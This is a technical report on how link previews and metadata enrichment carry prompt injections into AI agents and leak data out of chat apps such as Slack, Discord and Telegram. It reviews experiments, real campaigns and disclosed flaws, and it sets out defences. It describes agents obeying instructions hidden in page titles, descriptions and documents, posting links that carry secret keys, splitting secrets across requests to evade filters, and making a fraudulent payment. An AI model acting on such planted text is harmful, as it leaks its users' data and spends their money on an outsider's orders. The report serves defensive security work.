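# Automatic content enrichment as a prompt injection channel for AI agents

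## What automatic enrichment is and how its text reaches an agent

Automatic content enrichment is any step in which software adds content that nobody asked for to a message, a query or an alert. The most familiar example is the link preview, which developers also call unfurling. When someone posts a link to a news article in a Slack channel, Slack fetches the article and adds a card under the message with the article's title, a one-sentence description and a picture. The words on the card come from whoever runs the website, not from the person who posted the link.

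The card is a convenience for human readers. If an AI assistant also reads the channel, to answer questions about the team's discussions or turn messages into tasks, it receives the card's text along with the messages. That text comes from someone outside the company, and if it contains an instruction, the assistant may carry it out.

Assistants like this one are agents, which are language models that can carry out tasks with tools, such as reading mail, fetching pages or posting messages. An agent's context window is all the text the model has when it produces its next output. It includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and any text that tools and automatic steps have brought in. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in outside content that enters the context window, and the model follows them as if its user had given them.

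### Why a model has no dependable marker for data

Databases have a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something harmless, such as a name, and a carelessly written program lets the database run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database cannot run the input as a command.

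That cure does not work for language models, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A model receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with no separate slot for data, and predicts the next token from all the earlier ones. In the post's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a line in the CV asking for approval, the model may treat that line as an instruction instead of data.

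Developers also try to separate instructions from data in other ways. They put outside text between tags and tell the model that everything inside is data, or they train models to prioritize real instructions over text in the data that resembles them. Some run a detector over the incoming text. David C grants that such techniques can make an attack harder, but sees them as imposing a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and thinks it quite likely that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection. The tags themselves are just more text in the same sequence. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at eBay, uses the term "context flattening" for the way web text is placed beside the user's request and the developer's instructions, so that the difference in authority between them almost disappears.

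A model does not obey every instruction it reads. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and some other sources for instructions aimed at AI systems. They then asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of these instructions. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received a page as plain text, and in 1.1% when they received a snapshot that kept the structure of the page as a browser displays it. Structure therefore seems to give a model some clue that a piece of text is out of place.

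A preview card drops most of that structure because the title and description reach the reader as plain strings. The low percentages should also give an agent's designer little reassurance. Most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected were crude, such as demands that the model return random numbers, and many came from site owners who wanted to keep automated crawlers off their content. Attempts to steal data were rare, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who targets a particular agent.

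### From link to card to context window

According to Slack's *Unfurling links in messages*, when a message contains a complete web address, including the http or https, Slack's servers send a request to that address. They have to do this for every address in a message, because only the response shows whether the link leads to an image, a video or a page of text.

Slack then reads a text page's metadata, the fields that describe the page to software and that readers may never see. It looks for two common sets of fields, Open Graph and X Cards, where site owners write the title, description and image they want other services to display. Slack builds a card from these fields and attaches it to the message.

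The metadata need not match the visible page, so a person who opens the link and reads the article carefully may still never see the description shown on the card. Slack also sends the request before it decides whether to show a preview, so the site may have received a request even if no card appears under the message.

Discord describes much the same process for its chat service. When someone shares a link, a program called Discordbot visits it, collects the title, description and image, and may temporarily store a copy of a linked image or video. It does not crawl the web at other times.

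Slack also lets another company's app supply the card. The company registers up to five domains, Slack notifies the app whenever a matching link appears, and the app can send back text, images and buttons. Slack can send that notice as soon as a user pastes the link into the message box, before the user sends the message. The user can still remove the preview at that point, but the app has already received the address.

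The card then has to get from the channel to the model. An app can request a Slack channel's recent messages, and Slack's *conversations.history method* gives sample responses. In one of them, a user's short remark with a link is in one field, and a separate attachment holds the name of a service, a sentence about the linked page and the address of a thumbnail. Slack does not label this attachment as a link preview, but it looks like one, and Slack's guide to unfurling also treats a preview as an attachment to the message.

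According to Discord's *Message Resource*, an app without permission to read message content receives empty values for both a message's text and its embeds, the fields that hold preview cards. This implies that an app with permission receives both. A developer who passes the whole record of a conversation to a model therefore also passes on the website owner's words, unless the code removes them first.

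### What the request reveals, and who sends it

Fetching a web page sends its full address to a server. The domain in the address determines which server receives the request, and the rest can contain almost any text its author chooses. Websites commonly record the full addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out, so private information in an address ends up in the site operator's records. The request may happen in the background, for instance when an app previews a link, and the user may never notice.

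The site also receives the IP address of the machine that made the request, from which the site's operator can estimate a location, and usually the name of the requesting software. Security researcher Johann Rehberger posted a link to his own server through a Slack app. In Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, he showed the resulting log entry, which listed the software as "Slackbot-LinkExpanding".

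The app's design determines whose IP address the site sees. Mysk's *Link Previews* (2020) compared popular chat apps on iPhones and Android phones and found four designs. The apps may have changed since, but the available designs are still the same four.

| Who fetches the page | Whose IP address the site sees | Apps with this design in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's device | The sender's | iMessage, Viber, WhatsApp, Signal with previews on |
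| The receiver's device | The receiver's, before any tap on the link | Two apps that Mysk did not name |
| The app's server | The server's | Discord, Facebook Messenger, Google Hangouts, Instagram, LINE, LinkedIn, Slack, Twitter, Zoom |
| Nobody | Nobody's | Threema, TikTok, WeChat, Signal with previews off |

Mysk considered it plainly unsafe for the receiver's device to fetch the link, because a stranger could learn someone's rough location just by sending one. Having the sender's device fetch it is based on the assumption that people trust the links they send. That assumption is fair for people, but less reliable when the sender is an agent that has just read a stranger's text.

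Fetching the link through a server hides both users' IP addresses, but it also gives the company behind the app a copy of whatever the link leads to, including a private document that the sender meant for one person. In the 2020 tests, Slack's servers downloaded up to 50 megabytes of a linked file. Instagram's had no limit, and several of them downloaded the same 2.6-gigabyte test file, for a total of about 24.7 gigabytes. Instagram's and LinkedIn's servers also ran code from the linked page for at least 20 seconds.

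LINE encrypts messages so that only the sender and receiver can read them, but it sent the links in those messages to its own server to generate previews. The server then passed both users' IP addresses to the linked site. LINE stopped sharing the IP addresses after Mysk reported the flaw, but defended using a server for previews.

When Slack's servers fetch a page, the request never crosses the network of the company running the agent, so the company's filter on outgoing traffic can't catch it.

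### Text coming in, data going out

Enrichment can therefore do harm in two directions, which discussions of link previews often confuse. In the inward direction, enrichment automatically brings text from a page that an outsider controls into an agent's context window. The danger is what the model does after reading it. The channel assistant from the opening example faces this risk.

When the model writes a link, the automatic request for its preview can also send private data to an outsider without authorisation, which security researchers call exfiltration. Embrace The Red described this in 2024 for a Slack chatbot that can analyse web pages. A hostile page causes the chatbot to post a link whose address contains private text from earlier in the conversation. Slack fetches the link to make a preview, and that text ends up in the hostile site's log.

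This route works even if nobody reads the resulting card and the fetched page has no metadata. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) is a short comment on Rehberger's post. In it, Simon Willison, who had coined the term "prompt injection" two years earlier, said he had not thought of this route before.

Previews matter so much in this direction because they can leak data without any mistake by the user. *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, by PromptArmor, a company that studies the security of AI products, explains that without previews the user would typically have to click the malicious link before any data left, whereas with previews the data can leave as soon as the agent's message arrives.

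An attack can use both directions without using link previews for both. In the attack that Lan and colleagues studied, hostile text comes in through an automatic preview, and the data leaves through the agent's own tool for making web requests. The distinction matters when choosing a defence, because keeping preview text away from the model does nothing about links the model writes, and switching off previews for the agent's messages leaves the cards on everyone else's messages in place.

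### The agent as a confused deputy

Long before language models, security engineers used the term "confused deputy" for a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its authority. The channel assistant can become one because it may be able to read private conversations and post messages on a user's behalf, which a website's owner cannot do. An instruction on the site's preview card is an attempt to make the assistant use those permissions for the owner.

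Lan and colleagues apply the comparison to agents with one change. In the traditional cases, they say, the program is unclear about whom it is serving. An agent serves its user throughout but cannot reliably work out what the user intended, that is, whether a given web request belongs to the task or comes from the text of a page. They also compare the attack with server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets someone else's server to send requests. The usual version requires some control over the parts of the request. With an agent, the attacker only needs to influence the model in ordinary language, and the model composes the request.

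David C also accepts the deputy comparison, but thinks it makes language models look safer than they are. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so designers have to assume that some attacks will succeed. They can make attacks less likely to succeed and limit what a misled model can do. If the remaining risk is too high, David C suggests, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

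### Three degrees of automation

How much control the user has over enrichment varies. At one extreme, software fetches content without any action by the agent's user, as when a colleague posts a link or a stranger sends a message and a preview appears. Lan and colleagues mention agents that fetch any address that comes up in a conversation, even if nobody has asked them to analyze the page. A cautious user can do little about such fetching except turn the feature off.

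In system selection, the user asks an ordinary question and the system decides which outside content to add before the model answers. Retrieval works this way, automatically searching for relevant documents or messages and adding them to the context window. In PromptArmor's *Data exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, the attacker posts a message in a public Slack channel, and Slack's AI search feature can retrieve it when answering a user who never joined that channel. That user has no way of knowing in advance whose messages the answer will draw on.

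The mildest case involves hidden fields. The user names a page and asks for a summary, knowing that the page comes from outside, and the system adds the page's title field, description and other metadata to what the model reads. A careful user could have declined to open a dubious page, but could not have inspected these fields, which normally only software reads.

Some cases involve more than one degree. For example, Slack may fetch a card without a request, and the card may then stay in the channel for a week until a user asks the assistant for a summary. The popular label "zero-click" describes an attack that doesn't need the victim to click a link or file, though the victim may still have to use the assistant in the normal way. Both unrequested fetching and system selection can therefore qualify, so the label doesn't identify the degree.

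In 2026 Lan and colleagues proposed the term "implicit prompt injection" for injection through automatic steps. They define it as a subclass of indirect prompt injection in which hostile instructions enter the context window through automatic system behaviour "that the user neither requests nor observes", such as previewing an address or extracting metadata. They contrast it with indirect injection, which they describe as instructions in outside material that the user explicitly retrieves. Taken literally, the two definitions conflict, because material the user never requested cannot be a subclass of material the user explicitly retrieves.

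Other researchers define indirect injection more broadly, which removes the clash. David C's definition requires only that an attacker without direct access to the system writes something that the system later processes and treats as an instruction. Khodayari and colleagues count instructions in metadata as indirect injection. Of the 15,387 instructions they found, 221 were in page titles and other metadata, many of them in the Open Graph fields that chat apps read for previews. "Implicit" is therefore best understood as the name of a route within a category that researchers already knew.

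The experiment behind the new term also tested one of the milder cases. Its simulated user always asked the agent to "summarize this page", so the user requested the page, and only some of the planted instructions were in fields that a reader would not see.

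## Instructions hidden in page titles and descriptions

*Silent Egress*, which Lan and colleagues published in February 2026, tests whether text in a page's title or description can make an agent leak private data. They ran the experiment on local machines, using an invented secret and their own server in place of an attacker's. The agent had a tool for making web requests and used qwen2.5:7b, an open model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

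In each run, a simulated user gave the agent a page's address and asked for a summary. The secret was already in the agent's context window. The page contained an instruction to contact the attacker's server and include the secret in the request, and the server recorded whatever arrived.

Lan and colleagues put the instruction in the page's title, its description (including the Open Graph fields), its body, or the text of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through a chain of redirects. In half of the runs, the instruction was to send the secret in pieces over several requests, which can evade filters that inspect each request separately. The researchers ran each of the 16 resulting configurations 30 times.

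The attacker's server received a request in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). Redirects made almost no difference. The position of the instruction also made little difference, as long as the agent only had to send the secret in one piece.

| Place of the instruction | Successes when the secret went in one piece | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 60 of 60 | 112 of 120 |
| Body | 60 of 60 | 108 of 120 |
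| Link text | 60 of 60 | 106 of 120 |
| Description | 58 of 60 | 97 of 120 |

For this model, a title was as dangerous as a whole page of text. A developer who passed on only the title and description for safety would have gained almost no protection here.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the user got an ordinary summary with no sign that the secret had leaked through the web tool. Someone who checked only the agent's replies would have missed about 400 of the 423 cases, so a tester also has to watch the agent's network traffic.

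Lan and colleagues also ran the agent 120 times on harmless pages, and it never contacted the attacker's server. This rules out stray traffic as the source of the 423 requests. The result was almost certain in advance, though, because a harmless page gives the agent neither the server's address nor a reason to contact it.

### How far the leak rate carries over to other agents

The 88.1% is the share of runs in which a request arrived, whether or not it contained the secret. This distinction makes little difference where the agent had to send the secret in one piece, because the first request contained sensitive data in 232 of those 240 runs.

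The reported numbers for split transfers contradict each other. Lan and colleagues define Leak@k as the share of runs in which sensitive data appears somewhere in the first k requests. For split transfers, they report a Leak@1 of 0.263 and a Leak@3 of 0.158. But any run that counts towards Leak@1 must also count towards Leak@3, so Leak@3 cannot be lower. Either the calculation or the definition is wrong. Until someone corrects the error, a designer should not rely on the paper's claim that splitting reduces leakage in the first request by 73%. The researchers also define a measure of how often every piece arrived, but give no result for it.

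Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up favoured the attacker. They placed the secret directly in the context window, gave the agent only a minimal system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and spelled out the format for using its tools. Elsewhere they call their success rates a lower bound, because the planted instructions were simple and a determined attacker would write better ones. Both points are reasonable. The set-up could make the 88.1% higher than the rate in real use, while the simple instructions could make it lower, so the figure is neither a lower nor an upper bound for an agent in real use.

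A more basic limit is that Lan and colleagues did not measure a leak rate for wholly unrequested previews. Their experiment shows that a title or description can take over an agent that is working on the page, but an agent that has to summarize a page has a good reason to read it closely. In a chat channel, a preview card may sit among dozens of messages while the user asks about something else. The model might then ignore the card, or it might follow the instruction just as readily.

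They also tested only one model. They argue that larger models might do worse, since a model that follows instructions more reliably may also follow planted ones more reliably. But in the 13-model test by Khodayari and colleagues, models with up to eight billion parameters followed the planted instruction in 4.2% of runs, compared with 1.2% for the largest open models and 0.6% for the two closed ones. None of those models had tools, so the test doesn't show how a large model with a web tool would behave.

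The same comparison shows that a small model alone does not explain the 88.1% leak rate. Even on plain text, where they were most vulnerable, the small models followed only 8% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected from real websites. The instructions in *Silent Egress* were written for the attack, and the agent had a tool that could carry them out. Those differences probably account for much of the gap.

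### Which defences stopped the leak

Lan and colleagues then compared defences, running each 30 times. They used a single configuration, in which the instruction was in the page's body, the agent reached the page directly, and the secret was sent in one piece. The comparison therefore did not test the defences against instructions in a title or description.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send the secret | Leak rate |
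|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 | 1.000 |
| Stricter system prompt | 20 of 30 | 0.667 |
| Delimiters around the page text | 30 of 30 | 1.000 |
| Stricter prompt and delimiters | 17 of 30 | 0.567 |
| Domain allowlist | 30 of 30 | 0 |

The stricter prompt instructed the model to follow only its user and treat web content as data. It helped, but the agent still leaked in two runs out of three. Delimiters that tagged the page text as untrusted had no visible effect on their own. With both the stricter prompt and the delimiters, there were 17 leaks instead of 20, a difference that could easily be chance in samples this small.

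The allowlist checks the address when the agent tries to use its web tool, without changing the model's behaviour. The agent tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, and the allowlist blocked every request because the attacker's domain was not one of the four on the list. This is the clearest result in the comparison because a rule outside the model prevented the leak even though the page had fully misled the model.

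Thirty runs is a small sample, so seeing no leaks is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true leak rate of almost 10%. If the true rate is p, the chance of no leaks in 30 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.095.

When testing an allowlist, the choice of test address matters more than the number of runs. A program that compares a domain with a fixed list will refuse the same outside domain every time, so another thousand runs with it would add little. Lan and colleagues deliberately chose a domain that was clearly off the list. They note that an attacker might instead send data through a permitted site that forwards requests or that the attacker has broken into, but they did not test this.

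They also report a leak rate of zero for three more filters, but those results are much weaker. One filter refused suspicious-looking addresses, another refused addresses containing words such as "password", and the last refused values that looked random, as secret keys usually do. The filters act only after the model has decided to make a request, so the number of attempts should have stayed near 30, as it did with the allowlist. Instead, the agent made an attempt in 25 runs with the address filter, 7 with the word filter, and none with the randomness filter.

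Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes rewrote the secret in a form that the word filter did not recognise, but those rewritten secrets should then have leaked, and the paper reports no leaks. For the randomness filter, they suggest that the model avoids random-looking values while such monitoring is active. But a model cannot react to a filter that it has no information about and that has not yet blocked anything. Something else must have changed between the conditions, perhaps the prompt or the way the researchers counted attempts. Because the randomness filter had nothing to block, its leak rate of zero is no evidence that it works.

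The address filter blocked 25 attempts, but this was to be expected. It blocked any address whose path contained one of a few suspicious words, and the path of the test's own collecting address contained one of them. A final condition with every defence switched on also produced no attempts, so it adds no evidence about the filters either.

Every run used a hostile page, so the comparison does not show how many legitimate requests each filter would have refused. A list of four domains may suit an agent that works only with a company's own systems, but it would severely limit one meant to research topics on the open web.

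### A separate test of the description field

Some independent evidence suggests that a description can steer a model. In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) made pairs of web pages that looked the same to a reader. One page in each pair was clean, and the other had an instruction hidden in one of eight places, including the description field, code comments and transparent text. They gave Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 9B both the page's code and its visible text, and asked for a one-paragraph summary.

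The hidden instruction visibly changed the summary for 41 of 140 pages with Llama 4 Scout and for 22 of 140 with Gemma 9B. The description field accounted for 17 of Llama's 41 cases, more than any other place, and for 6 of Gemma's 22. In one example, a model summarized a page of customer reviews in pirate slang, although the visible page had not changed.

These totals are a poor basis for ranking the hiding places, because Verma and Yadav assigned the places at random and report the number of successes for each place rather than the success rate. They also judged success by hand, and changing a model's tone is far easier than getting an agent to leak a secret. The experiment does show that the effect is not limited to the one model tested in *Silent Egress*. The larger of the experiment's two models was also more easily influenced, which fits Lan and colleagues' argument about capability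 better than the results from the 13-model test do.

### How common such instructions are on real websites

To find out how often web pages outside the laboratory contain hostile instructions, Khodayari and colleagues compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as demands to disregard earlier instructions, and searched for them in web pages and server responses. They found 31,206 matches. About half were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. After grouping similar matches and reviewing them, the researchers were left with the 15,387 instructions mentioned earlier.

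That total combines three sources, so it doesn't measure how common injection is. The first source is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers processed about half of its October 2025 edition and found 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. These pages belonged to 285 hosts (individual server names) out of 24.8 million, or about one in 87,000.

The other two sources, Censys and Shodan, are search engines for machines connected to the internet. The researchers searched them for responses containing suspicious phrases. This added examples to study, but it cannot show what share of the web contains such instructions. The paper's abstract obscures this limit by giving the combined total of instructions beside the number of addresses in the Common Crawl sample.

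The true number is probably higher, since the search covered only known phrases, mostly in English. Common Crawl leaves out most pages behind a login, including much of social media, and the search did not cover text inside images. A site could also show an instruction only to AI agents and give the crawler an ordinary page.

Most of the instructions were in parts of a response that browsers never display. In the table, a header is a line of information that a server sends along with a page, and structured data is a machine-readable description meant mainly for search engines.

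| Place of the instruction | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server headers | 7,887 | 6,444 | 1,648 |
| Ordinary page elements | 4,608 | 3,276 | 330 |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 1,611 | 76 |
| Comments in the page's code | 675 | 515 | 48 |
| Title, description and other metadata | 221 | 96 | 68 |

The last row matters most for link previews. Only 8 of the 221 instructions were in page titles. Even if all 96 pages came from Common Crawl, that would be about one page in 12 million, so a random link is very unlikely to produce a card containing an instruction. This rarity does little to protect an agent that reads messages from strangers, because an attacker who sends a link chooses the page and writes its title.

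Headers look like the main route, but much of their apparent spread across the web comes from the targeted searches of Censys and Shodan. Common Crawl yielded only 285 affected hosts for all places combined, so at least 1,363 of the 1,648 hosts with instructions in their headers must have come from those searches. One header name, X-LLM, appeared on 1,017 hosts, and an identically worded instruction to repeat a fixed text forever appeared on 1,018. Because these counts nearly match, one person or product may be behind both.

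A later scan supports this more modest reading. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) examined 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 edition for the security company Signals Corps. In that sample, 7,959 sites sent headers aimed at AI systems, but nearly all of them only pointed to another resource, such as a file written for AI agents. Only 30 sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those attempts were pranks. Andrews also tested headers on three current Claude models, which did not act on them by default. Headers reach a model only if the agent's fetching tool passes them along, and a designer can usually leave them out.

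Most of the instructions in ordinary page elements were also hidden from human readers. When Khodayari and colleagues reloaded the pages in January 2026, they found 2,703 of these 4,608 instructions hidden by methods such as tiny type, text in the background colour, or another element placed on top. Only 236 were visible, and most of the rest were no longer on their pages.

About 78% of the instructions were in the site's own content. Another 20% were in content that platforms host for other people, such as job advertisements or marketplace listings, and about 1% came from user interactions such as comments. A familiar domain name therefore does not reliably show who wrote the text on a page. The 10,000 most popular sites had lower rates overall, but job boards, web hosts and shops had higher rates even among popular sites.

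### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by aim, allowing more than one aim per instruction. The largest group, 8,894 instructions, was meant to disrupt AI systems, nearly always by making them produce nonsense. The researchers classed 4,093 as attempts to protect personal information or copyrighted work from automated reuse, and 3,096 as attempts to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that fills in a job application to include a telltale phrase. They also found 1,521 attempts to manipulate reputations, such as demands for a favourable review. They could not determine the purpose of 2,632 instructions.

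Only 13 instructions, on 10 hosts, were attempts to steal data. Nine targeted the system prompt and four targeted other secrets. At least one of the nine was in a metadata field, so the combination that *Silent Egress* tested occurs outside the laboratory, though only in a crude form.

The researchers grouped the instructions into 363 templates, and 54 of those covered 95% of all cases. Nearly every instruction told the model to drop its current task and do something else. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that defences should concentrate on these patterns first, which would catch the crude cases. But their search began with a list of such phrases, so it was bound to find mostly instructions that use them. It doesn't measure how many subtler instructions exist, such as a false claim that the agent must complete an extra step to finish its task.

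Of the affected Common Crawl pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy. Such long-lived, repetitive instructions look more like a site owner's standing notice to crawlers than an attack on a particular victim.

Google found a similar pattern in its own search of Common Crawl. It mostly found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. The few attempts at data theft were unsophisticated, and attackers did not seem to be using the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Google saw a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no underlying count, so the total may still be very small.

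By the summer of 2026 there was firmer evidence of criminal use. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. In both, the attackers manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find their sites, and hid instructions in off-screen text or structured data. One site posed as the documentation for a piece of programming software. It told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the fake site as genuine.

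Zscaler tested its own agent on these sites with 26 models, four of which made the fraudulent payment. Two models accepted the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but only when they could not compare it with the real one. According to Mascellino, the payment instruction was presented as a step needed to repair the user's code. An agent with permission to spend money could therefore mistake the payment for part of its job.

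## Link previews that send private data out of chat apps

In the publicly documented leaks involving link previews, the preview sent private data out, but the text that misled the agent came from another source, such as a web page, a document or a source-code file. None of these cases shows the text on a preview card taking control of an agent.

In each leak, a misled agent posts a link with private data in its URL. The chat app sends that data to the attacker when it requests the URL to generate a preview, so the attacker doesn't need access to the chat.

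An agent is exposed if it has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and can send data out. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*, published by Johann Rehberger in 2025, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", Simon Willison's term. A designer can easily overlook the third condition when link previews meet it. Even if an agent can only post to its owner's private channel, the app contacts an outside server to build a preview as soon as the agent posts a link to that server.

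### Slack apps, August 2024

Rehberger's first account concerned any Slack app that posts text written by a language model. Slack previewed links in messages from apps as well as people, unless the developer turned previews off. According to Slack documentation quoted by Embrace The Red, this default applied to incoming webhooks (addresses where programs can send messages for posting), Slack's ordinary posting command, and ephemeral messages, which only one person in a channel sees. Even a message with a single reader could therefore trigger a request.

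Rehberger's server log showed that Slack had visited a harmless link, but he did not demonstrate a complete leak from a named product. He described a hazard in a documented feature and addressed his advice to developers of Slack apps, who could remove the hazard themselves.

To do so, a developer adds two fields to the message that the app sends to Slack:

- `unfurl_links`, set to `false`
- `unfurl_media`, set to `false`

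The fields apply to one message at a time, so a program has to include them every time it posts model-written text. Rehberger also warned that an attacker can disguise the data in a link so that people reading the message don't see it. Asking staff to watch for odd links is therefore a poor substitute for the two fields.

### Anthropic's Slack connector, 2025

Nine months later, Rehberger reported that a popular program for reading and posting Slack messages through an AI agent did not turn off link previews, which Slack enables by default, when it posted or replied. The program is a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had published it as an example when it introduced MCP.

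Rehberger demonstrated two complete leaks. In one, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse a source-code file that contained instructions in invisible characters. The agent opened another file, which held secret keys, and posted a link containing them to Slack. In the other, a user asked the Claude Desktop app to summarise a document and post the summary for colleagues. An instruction in the document made the agent copy the latest message from one Slack channel into a link and post it in a different, private channel. Slack's preview request then delivered the message to Rehberger's server.

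Users can restrict the connector to one private channel, but the preview request still sends part of the message outside the organisation. Most AI systems ask for confirmation before an agent uses a tool. Someone who has set up this restriction may reasonably let the agent post without asking, because they expect the worst result to be a strange message that only colleagues can read.

PromptArmor's *What is the risk of each Microsoft Copilot* describes a related case in which a malicious file of add-on instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot Cowork send its own user an email or Teams message. Opening that message would leak files from the user's Microsoft storage. In both cases, a rule that limited only who receives a message would not have prevented the leak.

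Rehberger reported the connector's flaw to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the connector two days later, but Embrace The Red could not establish whether the report was the reason. Anthropic had no plans to fix security flaws in its archived connectors and agreed to public disclosure. The connector had more than 14,000 downloads a week at the time, and Rehberger estimated from this that there might be tens of thousands of vulnerable installations. Downloads are only a rough guide to installations, since one automated system may download the same program many times.

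The fix is to add the same two fields, both set to `false`, to the posting and reply functions. When Rehberger tested the altered connector, Slack no longer previewed the links. But Anthropic has stopped maintaining the connector, so each organisation that uses it has to make the change in its own copy or switch to another connector. Rehberger recommends connectors made by the company whose product they connect to, because that company is more likely to keep releasing security fixes. He also suggests giving the Slack app only the permissions it needs.

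### One flaw, two official-looking ratings

Rehberger did not expect Anthropic to list the flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. VulnCheck, a security company that can add entries, listed it on 2 July 2025 as CVE-2025-34072. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* rates the flaw as critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) also lists the score, but its entry, *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025), attributes it to VulnCheck and shows no score from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the database. Another US agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), did assess the flaw, less than seven hours after VulnCheck published it. GCVE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), a record in another public database, lists both VulnCheck's and CISA's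 ratings.

| | VulnCheck | CISA |
|---|---|---|
| Method | CVSS 4.0, which rates severity from 0 to 10 | SSVC, a set of questions that help an organisation decide how urgently to act |
| Ease of attack | Low complexity; no special conditions, privileges or user interaction | Not automatable |
| Known attacks | Not part of this score | Proof of concept only |
| Effect on the connector | High loss of confidentiality, no loss of integrity or availability | Partial |
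| Effect on other systems | High loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability | Not rated separately |

The two assessments differ mostly because they measure different things. VulnCheck's number is a base score, which estimates how bad a successful attack would be, regardless of whether anyone is carrying one out. CISA recorded that a public demonstration existed but that it had no evidence of real attacks, which can be true even of a severe flaw.

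The ratings of the effect are also compatible. In CISA's method, "partial" means that an attacker gains neither full control of the software nor access to everything in it. VulnCheck found that the attacker could read private data through the connector but could not alter or disable it. A partial effect can still cause serious harm if the data includes a company's secret keys.

The two bodies disagree more about how easy the attack is. VulnCheck rated it as simple and free of special conditions. CISA rated it "not automatable", meaning that an attacker cannot reliably automate every step from finding victims to exploiting the flaw. CISA's rating seems to fit this case better, because the connector usually runs on a user's own computer, where an attacker cannot find it by scanning the internet, and the hostile text has to reach an agent that uses it. Rehberger also thought the risk was greater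 when an attacker knew how an organisation used the connector and where to plant the text.

Parts of the 9.3 score are hard to justify from the published demonstrations. VulnCheck recorded no user interaction, but both demonstrations began with a user asking an agent to work on a hostile file. VulnCheck also gave the highest rating for changing and disabling other systems, though both demonstrations leaked data without doing either. A stolen key might let an attacker do such things, depending on the key. The record also files the flaw under "HTTP Response Splitting", an attack that plays no part in this leak, so the other fields may not all have been weighed carefully.

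Rehberger scored the flaw at 7.5, which is high but not critical. Out of curiosity, he also asked several chatbots to score it. Grok gave 9.3, ChatGPT 9.1 and Gemini 8.7, while Claude declined to answer. Gemini's lower score was based on the assumptions that the attack needs some user involvement and doesn't affect the integrity or availability of other systems. ChatGPT and Grok used an older version of the scoring system, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the spread shows how much the score depends on such assumptions.

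A forecast dated 27 October 2026 in the GCVE record gives a 0.43% chance of exploitation in the following 30 days, lower than for about 63% of vulnerabilities with a forecast of this kind. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the models behind such forecasts are trained largely on attacks that security sensors have observed, and a leak through Slack's own servers may never pass one.

The three ingredients of the lethal trifecta tell a particular organisation more about its risk than either rating does. A connector that posts fixed notices about software builds, with no outside text in the agent's context window, carries little risk from this flaw. The same connector is dangerous when used by a coding agent that reads strangers' files and can open a file of keys.

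### OpenClaw over Telegram, February 2026

OpenClaw is an agent that people run themselves and talk to through chat apps. In February 2026, PromptArmor reported that OpenClaw's default Telegram configuration exposed users to the same kind of leak. PromptArmor called the risk "largely unrecognized", although Rehberger had published it, with a fix, eighteen months earlier.

With the Slack connector, the agent had to use a posting tool, and a cautious user could insist on approving each use. OpenClaw needs no posting tool when someone talks to it through Telegram, because its ordinary reply is already a chat message. If hostile text leads it to include a link containing private data in that reply, the preview request follows at once, and the user has no separate tool call to refuse.

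OpenClaw already had a setting to prevent this. Users can add `linkPreview: false` to the `telegram` object inside `channels` in the configuration file, `openclaw.json`. PromptArmor reported that its test server no longer received data after this change.

The setting was older than PromptArmor's report. OpenClaw's *grammY Integration (Telegram Bot API)* (2026) records a correction made on 25 January 2026 so that the program also respected `linkPreview` in a fallback case. The need for this correction is a good reason to test a privacy setting after changing it. Previews stayed on by default, so the setting did not help owners who did not know about it.

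PromptArmor also invited the public to test other combinations of agents and apps. Participants had their agents send a link to a PromptArmor website that recorded preview requests. They could see whether the chat app had fetched the link and what data had arrived in the address. They could also report which agent had caused a request and which combinations had produced none. The test has since ended. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* listed Slack, Discord, and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, among the exposed platforms.

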